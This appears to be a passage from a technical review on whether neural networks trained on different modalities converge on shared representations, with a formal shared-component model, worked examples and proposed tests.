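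The clearest way to test whether models share local neighbourhoods or only coarse categories is to compare each item's ten nearest neighbours in a gallery of a million items. If "local" has its usual meaning, Gröger and colleagues' hypothesis predicts substantial agreement that grows as models improve, while Koepke and colleagues predict very little agreement. Koepke and colleagues would be wrong if separately trained image and text models came close to the same-modality ceiling in such a gallery, or if the models failed to agree even on broad categories.

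Gröger and colleagues also disagree with Lu and colleagues about distances. Suppose two models always produce the same neighbours, but one places them twice as far away in some regions as in others. The models would share neighbourhoods but not profiles.

The constraint hypothesis needs a measure of how much two systems' constraints overlap, fixed before anyone compares their representations. The hypothesis would fail if systems with little overlap aligned as well as systems with a great deal. Bosch and colleagues also list differences between networks that are identical except for their random starting values. The hypothesis has trouble explaining these differences, because the networks share the same architecture, data and objective. Counting the random start as another constraint would make the hypothesis even harder to refute.

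The information cap and the constraint hypothesis make different predictions about two large image models trained on the same photographs with different objectives. Both models receive the same information, so the cap predicts that they will converge as they grow, whereas the constraint hypothesis predicts a lasting, systematic difference.

### A formal version

One way to make partial convergence precise is to split each representation in two. Let $s$ be the shared factors of a scene, meaning the properties that every modality under study conveys, such as which objects are present. After subtracting its mean, the vector that model $m$ computes from its observation $x_m$ is

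$$f_m(x_m) = A_m\,u(s) + r_m(x_m).$$

Here $u(s)$ is a list of $k$ numbers that depends only on the shared factors and is the same for every model. Its entries have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. The matrix $A_m$ maps these numbers into the model's coordinates. The remainder $r_m$ is uncorrelated with $u(s)$ and can contain anything else, such as the viewpoint of a photograph or the wording of a caption.

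The claim needs two further conditions. Each $A_m$ must have rank $k$, so that all $k$ entries of $u$ can be recovered from every model's shared part. Otherwise, the formula would fit any two models, since half the entries could describe one model and half the other. The remainders of different modalities must also be uncorrelated, or the models would share something that $u$ leaves out.

Under these conditions, a linear map turns one model's shared part into another's:

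$$A_1u(s) = A_1A_2^{+}\,\bigl(A_2u(s)\bigr),$$

where $A_2^{+}$ is the matrix that recovers $u$ from $A_2u$. If the columns of each $A_m$ are perpendicular and have length 1, this map is a rotation of the shared part, as in Balestriero and LeCun's account.

Suppose that $u$ is 1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere. An image model represents an object as $(3u, c)$, where $c$ is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and a touch model represents it as $(u, w)$, where $w$ is 1 for warm and −1 for cold. Colour, warmth and shape are independent. Multiplying the touch model's first number by 3 gives the image model's first number, but neither of the touch model's numbers helps predict the image model's second. The touch model therefore predicts 90% of the image model's variance. If the image model were $(u, 3c)$ instead, the touch model would predict only 10%. The claim that the models partially converge is true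 in both cases, so it should specify how much of each model's variance is shared.

The remainder doesn't have to be independent of the shared factors. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) splits representations into a shared component and a private one. The two had little linear relation, as the method ensures, but their dependence was much stronger on a measure that also detects nonlinear relations. For example, if brightness varies symmetrically around zero, its square is uncorrelated with it but completely determined by it. One model might represent only brightness, and another might also represent its square. The second model's remainder would then contain information about a shared factor, in a form that no linear map from the first model could reproduce.

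The same paper found that a small shared component was better for classifying photographs than a private component of the same size. Both components approached the full representation as they grew, so the difference disappeared. Researchers testing the formal claim therefore need to choose the component size $k$ before looking at the results.

### Testing the claim without circularity

Researchers should define the shared factors before testing the models, because the test would be circular if they counted whatever the models agree on as shared. They can then use one set of items to choose the layers, fix $k$ and fit the maps, and a different set to test the predictions. The test items should include kinds of object absent from the fitting data, as in the experiment with zebras.

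The test should also check the predicted failures. If a linear map from text vectors could predict the image model's remainder on new photographs, the researchers would have defined the shared part too narrowly. If only a nonlinear map could predict it, the models would share information but organise it differently, and a linear account would miss that information.

**New models.** A shared part that belongs to the scenes should also appear in models that played no role in finding it. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) provides a suitable design, which places image and language models in one common space by learning a separate transformation for each model from captioned COCO photographs. To test the formal claim, researchers could build this space without one of the models, keep it fixed, learn the omitted model's transformation from half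 of a new set of photographs, and predict its vectors for the other half. If the omitted model matched the common space only after they changed the space, the supposedly shared part would depend on which models they had started with.

**A third modality.** The formula can also predict how well two modalities agree from how each of them agrees with a third. Take one shared factor and one direction in each model, and let $\rho_{12}$, $\rho_{13}$ and $\rho_{23}$ be the correlations between images and text, images and sound, and text and sound. Let $h_1$ be the fraction of the variance in the image direction that the shared factor explains. Then

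$$\rho_{23} = \frac{\rho_{12}\,\rho_{13}}{h_1}.$$

If images correlate at 0.6 with text and at 0.4 with sound, and $h_1$ is 0.8, text and sound should correlate at 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.3. A measured correlation of 0.5 would suggest that text and sound share something that the images do not show, such as spoken words. The claim would then have to include a separate part shared by each pair of modalities, as well as one shared by all three.

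Rendered scenes would be best for this test because $h_1$ is hard to estimate from photographs. Two photographs of a scene share visual details that text and sound omit, so estimating $h_1$ by comparing them would give too large a value and make the predicted correlation too small.

Balestriero and LeCun have done part of such a test by applying a rotation fitted on captioned photographs to video without refitting it. After they averaged the frames of each clip, the right clip ranked first among 1,000 for 16.5% of captions, compared with 0.1% by chance and 31.2% for CLIP. This shows that the rotation works on a new kind of data, but video frames are still images, so this does not test an independent third modality.

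### What the weaker claim still supports

If all modalities led to the same representation, data from any of them should help train models of the others. Huh and colleagues suggested there should even be an exchange rate between pixels and words. Under partial convergence, that rate would depend on the task. Text could reduce the number of images a model needs to learn which objects tend to occur together, but no amount of ordinary text would show the exact pose of a dog in a new photograph.

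Schnaus and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which unpaired data from other modalities improved single-modality models. Partial convergence is enough to explain such gains, but it does not support replacing one modality with another. According to Koepke and colleagues, advocates of learning from language alone have treated the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as support for their approach, since text is the most convenient kind of data. Koepke and colleagues note that one could make the same argument for learning from vision alone. Both arguments fail for any task that requires information specific to an excluded modality.

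Translating between two models without paired data, by matching their geometry, can only recover what the models share. Schnaus and colleagues connected a text model to an image generator without captioned photographs. The generated pictures usually showed the right kind of object and scene but often lacked finer details. No translation method can recover details that the caption omits.

The method still worked when Schnaus and colleagues took photographs and captions from different collections, so hidden pairs in the data do not explain its success. On average, 24% of candidates lay closer to an item than its true match, compared with 15% when the photographs and captions both came from COCO. The method also worked outside images and text. Across pairs of models from seven fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, CKA explained 69% of the variation in how well the method worked.

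Computing CKA requires pairs, so researchers cannot yet tell from unpaired data alone whether a match will succeed. A few pairs are worth collecting, both to check the match and to improve it. With 20 captioned photographs, the method of Schnaus and colleagues classified images at least as well as five of seven other methods that had 1,000.

**Grounding from text alone.** The symbol grounding problem is the question of how words come to refer to things in the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated it with an octopus that listens in on messages sent through an undersea cable. The octopus learns which words follow which, but has never seen the things they describe. Full convergence would seem to solve this problem, because the octopus would eventually form the same representation as someone who had seen those things.

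With partial convergence, the octopus could learn how the shared factors relate to one another, but it would still need to connect them to things. A few connections might make others easier to learn. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation by Aho and colleagues in which a learner had to match two new words to two new images. It chose the pairing that best aligned the words' relations to concepts it already knew with the images' relations to those concepts. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and 90% with 83, compared with 50% by chance. The task was easier than learning from raw experience because the simulation used the same kind of embedding for words and images.

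Ramidi and Scharp accept that models of different modalities share relational structure, but reject the inference that this structure is a fundamental level of reality. The structure might instead reflect human brains, cultures and environments. That possibility is a serious problem for the Platonic interpretation but a smaller one for grounding, because human words are also products of those conditions. To understand "dog", a model needs to connect the word to what people call dogs, even if some intelligent systems would not group those animals together. But text may provide too little structure for a model to connect words to a particular voice or texture that people rarely describe.
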